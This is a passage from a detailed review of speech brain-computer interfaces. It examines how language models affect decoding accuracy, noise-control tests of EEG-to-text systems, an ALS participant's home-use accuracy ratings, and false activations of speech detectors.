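| MAS-BIT, 2026 | Writes the sentence from brain activity | 6.93% | 3.61% |

Rewriting gives the lowest error rates, so systems that use it print, on average, fewer words the user did not attempt. In the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, rewriting cut errors by about 20% on T12's sentences and 57% on T15's. Some of that gain comes from using several decoders, since one may get right what another gets wrong. The second-placed team in 2024 reduced its errors by adding a second decoder, without rewriting.

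The average does not measure how far a wrong sentence strays from the attempt. In a system that chooses between candidate sentences, each candidate must match the phoneme probabilities well enough to stay in the search, so a wrong sentence often sounds something like the right one. That can help a listener who knows the user. Someone expecting "How is your cold", for instance, might recognise it from "Your old". A rewriting model has no such limit unless its designers add one. Feghhi and colleagues' rewriting model, for example, receives only ten written sentences, not the brain recording.

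*Myovox* (2026) describes a possible example from a system that records brain activity from outside the head. The network that reads the signals had a word error rate of 55% on its own. An n-gram model lowered it to 43%, and a large language model that wrote the sentence lowered it to 39%. But the share of wrong letters rose from 28% to 31%, which suggests that the remaining wrong words were less like the correct ones. Recordings from outside the head are much noisier than those from an implant, so the effect may be smaller in implants.

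Designers can check a decoded sentence against an estimate of the sounds the user attempted. In *Decoding the decoder*, Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) had a network generate several candidate sentences from T12's brain activity. They converted each candidate into phonemes and compared the phonemes with the network's separate estimate of what T12 had tried to say. Choosing a candidate using both this comparison and a language-model score lowered the word error rate from 25.6% to 19.4%.

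### When a new word is right

MAS-BIT's final language model receives the brain activity directly, along with the two drafts, including up to 16 alternatives for each word or word fragment. It then writes its own sentence. In 80 cases, both drafts were wrong and the final sentence was exactly right. In 62 of those, the final sentence contained a correct word that was in neither draft.

Zhang and colleagues tested where those words came from by removing the final model's direct brain-activity input and leaving the drafts in place. All 62 corrections disappeared, so the final model hadn't simply guessed plausible words from the drafts. A word that appears on no list can therefore still come from the user.

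The final model didn't seem especially prone to replacing rare words either. When only one draft had the right word, the model kept it in 84% of 951 cases and lost it in the other 156. For words missing from the training sentences, it kept 90%. The 62 successes don't include any new words that were wrong, and a full assessment would have to count both.

A language model that builds text from fragments of words isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, so it could spell a surname that T15's speech decoder can't print. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the wider field, notes that the predicted text then depends partly on what the language model has already learned. The review suggests testing both designs on the same intended content to see whether the one without a fixed vocabulary preserves the distinctions the user was making.

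### Invented phrases in speech recognition

A language model that writes freely can also add whole phrases. The best-known measurements are of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which turns recorded sound into text one piece at a time. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language impairment usually caused by brain damage. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people.

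Whisper invented text more often for the speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer. This is probably because silence gives the model almost nothing to transcribe, but it is still trained to produce plausible words. The reader sees fluent text with no sign that part of it came from a pause.

Those tests used 2023 versions of Whisper, and researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced more than 75% of the false text that one version produced from non-speech sounds to three of the 20 attention heads in its decoder. Attention heads are small components that select which information to use. Retraining those three cut the false text by more than 80% and barely affected accuracy on real speech.

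*BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) adapted a large speech-recognition model, which the MAS-BIT paper identifies as Whisper, to read brain recordings. Its error rate on T15's data was 10.2%, or 8.7% with training data from other people. Neither error rate separates invented phrases from misrecognised words. MAS-BIT uses the text-writing part of another speech recogniser.

T15's system has some protection against such inventions. During a pause, its neural decoder should give most of the probability to silence or "blank", so a candidate with an extra phrase would need sounds that the recording barely supports. A model that writes freely lacks that constraint, though designers can limit the length of its output. MAS-BIT stops after 24 word fragments for T12 and 29 for T15, which prevents it from adding whole paragraphs but still allows a short invented phrase.

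The benchmarks are a poor test of how often the language model would add words in conversation. T12 and T15 were repeating sentences from a screen, so they had little reason to pause mid-sentence to search for a word. People whose language is impaired by a stroke or ALS may pause much more often, as the speakers with aphasia did in the Whisper study.

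## How much of the accuracy comes from the brain signal?

A word error rate measures the neural decoder and the language model together, so a low rate could mean that the recording was clear, that the language model predicted well, or both. According to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), every high-performing speech implant depends heavily on knowledge of which word sequences are likely. The simplest way to measure this dependence is to score the same recordings with and without the language model.

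### The early trials

In 2021, Moses and colleagues compared decoding with and without a language model. Their participant attempted 50 sentences three times each, all built from the same 50 words. For each attempted word, a classifier gave a probability to every word in the vocabulary. When the system chose the most probable word each time, the median word error rate was 60.5%. When the team added a language model trained on sentences that used only those 50 words, the median fell to 25.6%, and 80 of the 150 attempts had no errors.

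The team also had the language model generate random sentences without the brain signal, and scored them against the sentences the participant had attempted.

| What the system used | Median word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 92.1% |
| Brain recordings only | 60.5% |
| Both | 25.6% |

These figures don't divide the accuracy neatly into a share for each part. Adding the language model to the recordings removed 35 percentage points of error, but adding the recordings to the language model removed 66. The language model was nearly useless on its own, yet it eliminated more than half of the errors the classifier made alone. The classifier probably often ranked the right word just below its first choice, and the neighbouring words were enough to correct it. In a separate test with single words and no language model, the classifier was right 47.1% of the time, compared with 2%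 for guessing.

Willett and colleagues (2023) used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a decoder that outputs phonemes, so their results need a different comparison. Olak and colleagues cite a phoneme error rate of 19.7% for T12 before any language model was applied, and *Brain-to-Language Decoding* gives her word error rate afterwards as 23.8%. The word error rate can be higher even if the language model helped, because a single wrong phoneme can spoil a whole word. If phoneme errors were independent, 48% of three-phoneme words would contain at least one. On that rough estimate, the language model and the dictionary repaired about half of the damaged words. Cinà notes that rescoring with a large language model later reduced the word error rate to 17.4%.

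Limiting the vocabulary to 50 words lowered T12's error rate to 9.1%. A short word list, like a language model, helps by ruling out most of the alternatives before the user tries to speak. The clearest measure of T12's brain signal is therefore the single-word test, which used no language model and reached 94% accuracy on 50 words. That is twice the accuracy Moses and colleagues obtained, although the two trials used different electrodes and classifiers.

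Metzger and colleagues measured phoneme errors before and after applying the language model. Bravo-3 silently attempted 249 sentences that were not in the neural decoder's training data, using a 1,024-word vocabulary. The median phoneme error rate was 29.4% for the decoder alone and 18.5% for the full system, which had a word error rate of 25.5%. The team concluded that the decoder contributed more to phoneme accuracy than the language model did.

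However, the language model had an advantage in this test because its training text included the test sentences, which were new to the neural decoder. The team trained the language model on 18,284 sentences from Twitter and film scripts and drew the test sentences from that set. In a later simulation, the team enlarged the vocabulary to 39,378 words and retrained the language model on more text, which still included the test sentences. The word error rate rose only to 27.6%.

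Bravo-3's synthetic voice offers another comparison because it bypassed the language model. A second decoder converted her brain activity into a series of speech sounds, and software turned those into audio. When people recruited online wrote down what they heard, their median word error rate was 54.4%, about twice that of the text system. Part of the gap may come from the voice decoder's smaller training set. The listeners also knew English, so they could infer some words from context, as a language model does.

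### Better decoders and stronger language models

Researchers can test whether accuracy now depends more on the decoder or the language model by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025) report results for both changes on 1,200 of T12's sentences in *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*. They trained their new decoder, a transformer, with about half of each recording hidden in short stretches, so that it couldn't rely on a few informative moments.

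| Neural decoder | With a 3-gram model | With a 5-gram model and OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Older recurrent network | 15.25% | 11.12% |
| New transformer | 12.27% | 8.54% |

The new decoder lowered the error rate by about three percentage points with either set of language models, and the stronger language models lowered it by about four with either decoder. The gains from reading the brain better and from predicting English better therefore add together, at least at this level of accuracy.

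Feghhi and colleagues warn that the table may make the large language model look better than it is. T12's sentences came from Switchboard, which is public and may have been in OPT-6.7B's training data, whereas a user's own sentences would not have been. Neural decoders can have the same problem. Cinà found that 83 of the 978 T15 sentences in his main test also appeared, as text, in the decoder's training data, though leaving them out changed none of his conclusions.

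Olak and colleagues tested how well a language model chooses among candidate sentences by their wording alone. Their network is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in the whole recording and then produces the sentence piece by piece. It generated up to 148 candidates for each of 880 sentences from T12, and the team compared several ways of choosing among them.

| How the system chose the sentence | Word error rate |
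|---|---|
| The network's first answer, with no choice among candidates | 25.6% |
| Language-model score only | 27.2% |
| Closeness to the network's own phoneme estimate only | 23.2% |
| Probability of the candidate's phonemes given the recording only | 22.6% |
| All three scores combined | 19.4% |
| The best candidate every time | 14.5% |

Choosing by language-model score alone gave worse results than not choosing at all. Most of the candidates already resembled English, so the most natural wording was a poor guide to what T12 had tried to say. Scores based on her brain activity did better. The last row is a limit that no system could reach in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer.

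The part of this network that writes words began as BART, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The team also tried an identical network that started from random settings. Its error rate was 25.8%, almost the same as with BART, so BART's earlier training contributed very little. But even the network that started from random settings learned which words tend to follow which from about 8,800 training sentences. Removing the external language model therefore doesn't remove all influence of English word patterns, and the network still produced fluent errors, such as turning "We were promised civil liberties" into "We were most several places".

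Mistakes are easier to see when a system writes single letters. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, trained a network to turn T15's recordings directly into letters, with no dictionary or language model. It got 23.8% of characters wrong across 1,426 sentences, compared with 30.0% for an older type of network. Some sentences were perfect. Others were easy to understand but visibly unreliable in places, such as "I like to enjoe my live in the cuntrry". The worst were gibberish, such as "Thon ne lases are pier" for "Some new types of furniture".

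Khanday and colleagues don't give a word error rate, but it would be far higher than the 6.67% that the benchmark system achieves on T15's sentences with its language models, because every misspelling would count as a wrong word. The character error rate also varied, from around 10% in early sessions to 40–45% in later ones, so a language model has many more errors to correct in some sessions than in others. The team suspects that the signal deteriorated, although T15's own research group found his speech-related activity stable.

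### What the candidate list allows

In systems that choose from a list of candidate sentences, the list shows how much the output depends on the final language model. For about one sentence in five, Cinà's lists included the right answer but did not rank it first, so the rescoring model determined whether T15 got his own words.

For the 11% of sentences where the correct version was missing from the candidate list, a stronger language model can only choose a wrong sentence that sounds better or has fewer wrong words. Choosing the best candidate every time would still leave 2.5% of words wrong. In Cinà's main test, the top candidates had an error rate of 8.1%, and the best rescoring method reduced it to 6.9%, so most of the possible improvement was not achieved.

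A sentence can be missing because the decoder gave its phonemes too little probability, or because the search dropped it because its wording was unlikely. The second cause is more worrying for a user with something unusual to say, because the brain signal may have been clear. Cinà's figures don't separate the two causes. To do that, researchers would need to calculate the neural evidence for each missing sentence from the phoneme probabilities.

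### Replacing the brain signal with noise

Researchers can also keep the language model and remove the brain signal. They might replace the recordings with random numbers, shuffle real recordings in time, or use recordings made while the participant was resting. If the output is just as accurate as before, the system wasn't using the brain signal.

The important comparison is between accuracy on real recordings and accuracy on noise. A language model that generates text freely will produce something from any input, so fluent text from noise doesn't prove that a system ignores the brain. Such text is still a practical danger, because neither the user nor the listener would notice if an electrode cable came loose.

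The best-known use of this control exposed a serious problem in another branch of the field. Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, without surgery, and several groups had reported turning these recordings into open-ended text. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) retested a leading method on ZuCo, a public collection of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained one version of the system on real EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each version on both.

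| Training input | Test input | Word error rate | Word error rate with teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 108.4% | 78.1% |
| EEG | Random numbers | 108.3% | 78.1% |
| Random numbers | EEG | 111.0% | 78.1% |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 111.0% | 78.1% |

These results are for a version built on BART. Two other language models, Pegasus and T5, gave similar results. A system that never received brain activity did about as well as one trained on real brain activity. A word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words also count as errors.

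Earlier studies had missed this because of an evaluation error called teacher forcing. A model that writes text predicts each word from the words before it. With teacher forcing, the researchers supply the correct earlier words at every step, whatever the model predicted. If the right sentence is "the nurse left the room", the model receives "the nurse" and has to predict the third word. If it predicts "took", that counts as one mistake, but it then receives "the nurse left" to predict the fourth. It never has to continue from its own errors, and it can get many words right from patterns in English alone.

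Teacher forcing is a normal way to train a model, but it is not a sensible test of communication, because nobody can supply the correct words in a real conversation. It raised the BART version's score on a standard measure of word overlap from 14% to 39%. Without it, the system produced sentences unrelated to what the person was reading. For a lukewarm film review, the version trained on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", while the output of the version trained on noise said that he "was educated at the University of Virginia".

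Later work found the problem in more than one method. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, ran eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically significant difference in performance between EEG and noise. They then collected new recordings in which each person repeated the same sentences on different occasions. The models did better with real EEG than with noise on these recordings, but the test measured how closely the EEG matched a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning, not whether the system could write the sentence.

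Abandoning teacher forcing doesn't by itself ensure that the words come from the brain signal. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pure noise to GLIM, an EEG model designed to work without teacher forcing. It still wrote fluent sentences with its usual openings, such as "He was" and "The movie". Their own system produces disordered fragments from noise, so a reader can at least tell that something is wrong.

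Other EEG researchers now include a similar control. In *EEGHyena2* (2026), replacing the information from each recording with averages from the training data made the output less like the correct text, although its length stayed about the same. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) reports a large drop in performance when random clues replace the ones its language model normally gets from EEG. Both results suggest that these systems use some information from the brain signal, though neither system is nearly as accurate as an implant.

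### Why implants pass the test

Metzger and colleagues ran a comparable control on an implant by shuffling Bravo-3's recordings in time and putting them through the whole system, including the language model. The real recordings gave significantly lower error rates for phonemes, letters and words. The random sentences that Moses and colleagues generated similarly measured what the language model could achieve with no recording at all. For systems that write freely, the nearest equivalent is the MAS-BIT experiment that removed the final model's direct access to brain activity.

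Even without such a control, the copy task rules out the possibility that the language model produces all the words by itself. The researchers choose the sentence and the software never receives any of it, so the only information about that particular sentence comes from the user's brain. In the invented example of "call me tonight", the language model gave the sentence a probability of about 1 in 1,100, so without the brain signal it would produce even that ordinary sentence only about once in 1,100 attempts. In 68% of cases, the top-ranked sentence from Cinà's decoder exactly matched the one T15 attempted.

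The argument holds even when the language model has seen the test sentences before. Bravo-3's language model was trained on 18,284 sentences, so a random pick would be right once in 18,284 tries. Her implant decoded about 45% of the test sentences without a mistake. Her brain activity must have supplied the information that identified them, though recognising a sentence from a known collection is easier than decoding a new one.

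Accuracy also falls when the recording is weakened instead of removed. When Feghhi and colleagues used only one of the two arrays in T12's area 6v and left the language model unchanged, the word error rate rose by nearly six percentage points, to about 18% for the new decoder. They also trained that decoder on 12 days of recordings and tested it on later ones. As T12's signals drifted, the error rate reached 65% on the worst day. The language model hadn't changed, but it couldn't make up for phoneme probabilities that were badly wrong. Because the search only accepts words from a dictionary, the output on such a day would still be correctly spelled English words.

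To correct for drift, the team let the decoder keep learning during use. After each sentence, the software treats the text that the language model helped to choose as correct and adjusts the decoder to fit it. This kept the error rate between 27% and 31% over the same later days, but it also gives the language model some influence over the decoder. If the system keeps printing "me" when the user attempts "Maeve", the decoder could gradually learn to classify the sounds of "Maeve" as those of "me", and the decoder's output would no longer be an independent check on the wording. T15's home system reduces this risk by learning from his conversations only when he has confirmed that the words are right.

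## How often is the output right in daily use?

By T15's own ratings, his implant printed exactly what he was trying to say in 53.3% of the sentences he attempted at home. In copy tasks, it got more than 99% of words right when he vocalised. Both results come from the 2026 paper by Card and colleagues. Only part of the difference comes from counting sentences in one case and words in the other. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence leaves 90% of the words right but makes the whole sentence count as wrong.

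### Two million words at home

The paper covers the period up to 678 days after surgery, during which T15 used the implant on 444 days, for more than 3,800 hours in total. He produced 1,960,163 words in 183,060 sentences, an average of 10.7 words per sentence, at 56 words a minute. At that speed, the words would take roughly 580 hours to say, so he wasn't talking for most of the time the system was on.

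Until day 281, a researcher had to set up the system in person, and T15 used it only a few times a week. After that, his care partners could set it up, and he used the implant on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day. About nine-tenths of the hours of use come from this later period, when he could talk whenever he liked.

After each sentence, T15 can correct the text and then rate it by looking at a button on the screen.

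| T15's rating | Share of sentences | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 53.3% | 97,600 |
| Right after he corrected it | 12.9% | 23,600 |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 47,800 |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | 14,100 |

The paper's abstract combines the first three rows and reports that T15 labelled 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct. That total includes sentences that the software got wrong and he repaired, so it reflects his corrections as well as the software's accuracy. On day 303, the researchers added a "one word wrong" rating at his request. The totals have no separate row for it, so those sentences are presumably counted as "mostly correct".

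After T15's corrections, about 61,900 sentences still contained at least one mistake, or roughly 140 for each day of use. Not all of these sentences would have misled anyone. When T15 sees that a sentence is ruined, he can try again. The second attempt presumably counts as a new sentence, so the total may include failed attempts at messages he later got across.

The 53.3% is also an average over several versions of the software. On day 412, about a third of the way through the period of independent use, the group fixed a major bug in the program that keeps the decoder up to date, and accuracy at home rose immediately. The group switched to a transformer around day 600. When Card and colleagues asked T15 whether he had noticed an improvement, his answer was "a resounding yes". The share of correct sentences rose over the study even though his sentences got longer, so by the end it was probably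 higher than 53.3%.

### Speed and accuracy in the copy task

The researchers periodically asked T15 to attempt 50 to 200 sentences shown on a screen. The system got more than 99% of words right at 30.6 words a minute when he vocalised, and 96.5% at 49.7 words a minute when he spoke silently.

The 99% accuracy figure comes from copy tasks in which T15 vocalised, but at home he came to prefer silent speech. Press reports sometimes apply the figure to daily use. For example, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes "99% accurate speech over two years of independent daily use".

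His preference for silent speech makes sense, because vocalising tires him and silent speech gave him about 48 correct words a minute in the copy task, instead of 30. But it also gave him more than five times as many wrong words a minute, about 1.7 instead of 0.3. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers note that T15 can fix mistakes on the screen at home, which makes the lower accuracy easier to accept.

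The researchers suggest that the participant moves his speech muscles more strongly and precisely when he vocalises, and that this gives the decoder a clearer signal. Their recordings only partly support this. They compared 1,857 vocalised attempts with 1,008 silent ones. One of the four arrays picked up a larger change in activity during vocalised speech, another during silent speech, and the other two gave mixed results.

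### How large is the gap?

To compare the copy task with daily use, both results have to be in the same units. If each word had the same chance of being right, and errors fell independently, the share of perfect sentences would be

share of perfect sentences = (word accuracy)ⁿ

where n is the number of words in a sentence. With the copy task's 96.5% for silent speech and T15's average of 10.7 words, this gives 0.965^10.7, or about 68%. He reported 53.3%. Running the formula backwards, 53.3% perfect sentences would require a word accuracy of about 94%. On this estimate, nearly 6% of words at home were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the silent copy task.

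The true accuracy at home was probably below 94%, partly because errors cluster. T15 told the researchers that the decoder sometimes gets "off track" and ruins a whole sentence. Five errors spoil only one sentence if they fall together, but could spoil five if they are spread out. When errors cluster, 53.3% perfect sentences therefore implies more wrong words than the formula suggests.

The other reason is that his sentences vary a lot in length. He often ran several together, and the longest utterance the system got entirely right had 215 words. Suppose half of his sentences had 3 words and half had 18, which gives almost the same average. A word accuracy of 96.5% would then produce 71% perfect sentences instead of 68%, and his 53.3% would correspond to a word accuracy of 93%.

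T15's ratings allow a separate estimate of how many words are wrong. He changed 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected, according to the paper. In the "mostly correct" group, he says that most sentences of more than ten words are between 85% and 95% right. In the "incorrect" group, more than a third of the words are wrong by his two-thirds rule, and half is a reasonable guess.

| T15's rating | Share of sentences | Words wrong | Contribution to the overall error rate |
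|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right after correction | 12.9% | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 10% (his estimate) | 2.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | 50% (a guess) | 3.9% |
| All sentences | 100% | | 8.1% |

This puts word accuracy at home at about 92%. The result would lie between about 87% and 94% if "mostly correct" sentences had 5% to 15% of their words wrong and "incorrect" ones had between a third and all of their words wrong. The calculation assumes that sentences in all four groups have the same average length, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

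So the error rate at home was probably about twice as high as in the silent copy task, although the comparison isn't exact. T15 vocalised during the earlier part of his home use, and the fair benchmark for those sentences is 99%, which would give about 90% perfect sentences and a wider gap. But the home figures also include the months before the bug fix, so some of the gap may come from that fault rather than from any difference between copying and conversation.

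### Why conversation is harder

Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in conversation was not consistently as high as with prompted sentences. They found it varied with T15's tiredness, how fast he tried to speak, the length of the sentence and the topic. A copy task controls most of these because the researchers choose the sentences and the session is short. At home, he used the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch.

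In a copy task the user also doesn't have to decide what to say, whereas someone composing a sentence may pause, change their mind halfway or start again. Copy-task sentences resemble the decoder's training data more closely than T15's own sentences do.

T15 blames most of his completely incorrect sentences on his search for the exact word, and told the researchers that without those sentences "you will get very different data". He may be right, but leaving them out would make the accuracy figure less useful, because people search for the exact word when the wording matters to them, and a speech implant should work in those moments too.

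Very short sentences are another weak point. Longer sentences are less likely to be perfect, but T15 finds them more likely to be at least 85% right. A listener can usually follow a long sentence with one mistake.

### Can anyone check the ratings?

All of the home figures depend on T15's judgement. When one of the paper's reviewers asked whether the researchers had tried to measure how accurate his ratings were, they replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had told him to be strict, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and had checked regularly that he understood the ratings. He also had a reason to be honest, because he knew that wrong ratings could make his decoder worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences.

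But the researchers couldn't verify any of this, because they had no record of what he had meant to say. They wrote that they could not reasonably ask him about every imperfect sentence.

Asking T15 about a random sample of a few hundred sentences would give a fair estimate, as long as the sample included sentences he had rated correct, since any mistakes he overlooked would be among those. He could type the intended sentence with his head-controlled mouse, which doesn't depend on the speech decoder. At his typing speed of 6.3 words a minute, 100 sentences of average length would take just under three hours. If he typed each sentence after seeing the implant's version, that version might influence what he remembered. Typing it beforehand would avoid this but make the test more like a copy task.

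The group already has a measure that doesn't rely on T15's judgement. To study the effects of sleepiness, the researchers compared the phonemes that the neural decoder ranked as most likely with those in the sentence the language model produced. A large difference means the language model changed a lot, so if T15 rated such a sentence correct, it would be a good one to ask him about. The measure alone can't show whether the sentence is wrong, because the language model's changes may have been correct.

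One of T15's estimates does fit the records. He said that when he opens the correction screen, he gets the sentence completely right 30–40% of the time. The system logged 23,566 fully corrected sentences, so at that rate he would have tried to correct between 59,000 and 79,000. That is plausible if he tries to correct most of his imperfect sentences, since about 85,500 were not right at first. He said that he now checks every sentence with a single mistake, and that he started after the researchers told him how important it was. The 12.9% therefore depends partly on their encouragement, and another user might correct far fewer sentences.

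The sentences he repaired were mostly close to right already, averaging 10.5 words, of which he changed 1.33. He says that in worse sentences he can almost always fix a word or two, even if he can't get everything right. Because he rates sentences after correcting them, some that he called "mostly correct" may have been worse before he fixed them.

Overlooked mistakes would have to be very common to change the overall picture. If 5% of the sentences T15 rated right at once contained an error he had missed, such as "the" for "a" or a dropped "not", the true figure would be 50.6%, not 53.3%. But nearly 4,900 sentences would have gone out with a mistake that neither T15 nor anyone else noticed. Small words in an otherwise normal sentence are the easiest to miss.

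The ratings also leave out some conversations. T15 can switch on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving anything, so his most private conversations may not be in the data. Three or four times a week he turns off the rating feature, usually for physical comfort, such as when he moves his chair out of range of the eye tracker. He also turns it off when he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects fewer than 1% of his sentences, which is too few to alter the averages. But the implant's accuracy in emergencies, when a wrong word could do the most harm, is unknown.

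### When confirmed sentences become training data

T15's ratings also affect the decoder, because Card and colleagues train it on the sentences he confirms as correct, excluding recordings that are too long or have too much electrical interference. At home he confirmed about 121,000 sentences, including ones he had corrected, while the public dataset of his copy-task recordings has just under 11,000.

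If T15 confirms a sentence that contains a mistake, the software learns to match his brain activity to a word he didn't attempt. One such sentence among thousands would make little difference, but if he regularly overlooks the same mistake, the decoder could learn to keep making it.

The system tests an updated decoder before adopting it, but the test might not catch this problem, because the test sentences include ones that T15 has confirmed. If the same overlooked mistake appears in both the training and test sentences, a decoder that reproduces it will score better.

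Corrections carry a similar risk. If T15 tries to say "afterwards" but settles for "later" because it appears on the screen, the sentence may still express what he meant. But it is wrong as training data, because it pairs the brain activity for one word with the sounds of another.

Sentences that the system already decodes well are the most likely to enter its training data. More training on these easy sentences may not help much with names, unusual words or very short answers. Corrected sentences partly offset this, since each includes at least one word that the system first got wrong.

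T15's ratings cannot directly inflate the copy-task results, because the researchers score that task against known answers. If wrong confirmations had seriously damaged the decoder, his copy-task accuracy should have suffered, but it reached 99.2% with the newest version. This is good evidence against widespread damage, but weaker evidence about the names and phrases T15 uses at home, which rarely appear in the copy task.

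His ratings could also improve even if the decoder didn't change, because he might learn to avoid words it gets wrong. His search for the exact word suggests that he doesn't do this much, and he told the researchers that he doesn't save particular conversations for days when the decoder is working well. Still, the ratings only compare the output with what he attempted, so they can't show whether he would have said something different with a better device.

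### Results from other participants

No one has published results from daily use on this scale for any other speech-implant user, so most comparisons have to rely on copy tasks. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for sentences of 10.7 words.

| Participant and test | Word accuracy | Perfect sentences |
|---|---|---|
| T12, copy task, 2023 | 76.2% | 5% (calculated) |
| T15, copy task, 2024 | 97.5% | 76% (calculated) |
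| T15, vocalised copy task, 2026 | Over 99% | About 90% or more (calculated) |
| T15, silent copy task, 2026 | 96.5% | 68% (calculated) |
| T15, own sentences at home, 2026 | About 92% (estimated) | 53.3% (his ratings) |

Stanford's hospital identified T12 as Pat Bennett, a former human resources director, when it announced her results. *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person's intended words to computer screen* (Goldman, 2023) describes about 25 training sessions of four hours each, in which she repeated between 260 and 480 sentences. She reached 62 words a minute, faster than T15 at home, but almost one word in four was wrong. Frank Willett, who co-led the study, called it "a scientific proof of concept" that was not yet ready for everyday use. At her error rate, about one sentence in 18 of the length T15 uses would have no errors.

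T15's results from 2024 were much better from the start. In his first session, the system passed 90% word accuracy after 30 minutes (Thompson, 2024, *Brain-Computer Combo Lets Mute Man With ALS 'Talk' Again*). *Brain-computer interface enables patient with ALS to speak* (epocrates, 2024) reports that accuracy exceeded 99% with a 50-word vocabulary and that he was soon communicating at about 32 words a minute. UC Davis' announcement, *Brain-Computer Interface Allows Man With ALS to ‘Speak’*, gave the accuracy as "up to 97%".

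The 2024 study covered the first 244 days after surgery, and its word error rate of 2.5% came from prompted sentences. Since then, the error rate for vocalised copy-task sentences has fallen below 1%. The error rate for the silent copy task in 2026 was higher than the 2024 rate, but T15 was speaking much faster, so this doesn't mean the decoder got worse.

For implants that produce a voice directly, researchers often measure intelligibility, or how many words listeners can make out. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported new results from UC Davis for a 46-year-old man with ALS. According to the article's summary, which the newspaper labels as AI-generated, word intelligibility was 94% after a reanalysis, and experts still want to see real-time tests. A listener can clearly hear a word that the user never tried to say, so intelligibility is not the same as accuracy in conversation.

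Some implants decode attempted hand movements instead of speech. In 2021 a Stanford team that also included Willett turned a paralysed man's imagined handwriting into text at 18 words a minute, according to Goldman. Card and colleagues cite an implant from 2025 that lets people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) type by attempting finger movements on a standard keyboard layout. A wrong letter usually shows up as a misspelling, unless a language model changes the misspelling into a different word.

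The first user of Paradromics' wireless implant has also begun to say sentences of her own. She is in her sixties and has a motor neuron disease, one of the group of conditions that includes ALS. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that she had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The company gives two examples, "Okay, I have a lot to say" and 20 words of advice to people considering the surgery, and says both matched her intended words exactly.

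The examples show that the system can produce a correct sentence that no researcher chose, but not how often it does, because the company picked them and gives no error rate. Two flawless examples would be just as easy to find among T15's sentences at home, more than half of which were also perfect.

But her case may offer a better chance to check the output. She can still speak a little, and her husband can often understand her. After the implant produces a sentence, she could try to repeat it aloud, and he could write down what he heard before seeing the text. This would give the researchers a second account of what she had meant to say, although it wouldn't work for someone who can no longer make recognisable sounds.

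## Can the implant speak when the user did not mean to?

T15's implant sometimes produced sentences while he was asleep. His accuracy ratings are a poor measure of this kind of failure, because they compare the output with what he was trying to say, and in his sleep he wasn't trying to say anything.

### How the software decides that speech has begun

One way to prevent false starts is to have the user switch the decoder on. According to *Distributed cortico-subcortical networks enable robust speech state detection from sparse intracranial recordings*, many high-performing systems still need a manual signal at the start and end of each utterance, which disrupts conversation. T15's decoder runs continuously and detects by itself when he tries to speak.

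When a detector mistakes stray brain activity for attempted speech, the language model can turn that activity into a sentence. The scoring rule only ranks candidates against each other, so it selects the best one even if all of them are poor matches. The decoder's silence and "blank" classes offer some protection, but not if the activity looks enough like phonemes.

Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, describe a detector with an extra check. They tested it on Bravo-3 and on Bravo-1, the man from the 2021 trial, using a vocabulary of ten words. It works in four steps:

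1. A network estimates, 200 times a second, whether the user is silent, preparing to speak, speaking, reading or listening. (Bravo-1's version left out reading.)
2. If the probability of speech stays above a threshold for half a second, the software marks the start of an attempt.
3. A second network examines four seconds of recording around that point and estimates whether the user was attempting speech, reading or listening.
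4. If it gives attempted speech a probability above 65%, a third network picks the word.

The participants read articles and listened to podcasts for 63 minutes in total, and neither activity set off the system. The only false activation in the study came from a laugh. The system detected 95.6% of Bravo-1's real attempts and 98.0% of Bravo-3's. When the researchers removed the second network and trained the first only on speech, false activations rose to as many as one every 27 seconds for Bravo-3 and one every three minutes for Bravo-1.

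But 63 minutes is a short test for a device that someone might use all day. Even with no false activations in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 21 minutes (the 95% upper limit), or about 27 in a 9.5-hour day like T15's.

*Don't put words in my mouth* reports that hearing speech can falsely activate a decoder, which suggests that listening is a real risk. The study used isolated syllables and few trials, and the researchers chose which stretches of recording to decode, so it doesn't show how often a complete system would make this mistake.

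Detectors can also get the timing wrong. In *Real-time detection of spoken speech from unlabeled ECoG signals*, a detector trained without sound recordings had a median timing error of about 530 ms in one participant with ALS. An error of that size could cut off a short first word such as "no". Silva and colleagues' four-second window allows for some of this error by starting up to a second before the detected onset.

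### False activations from gestures

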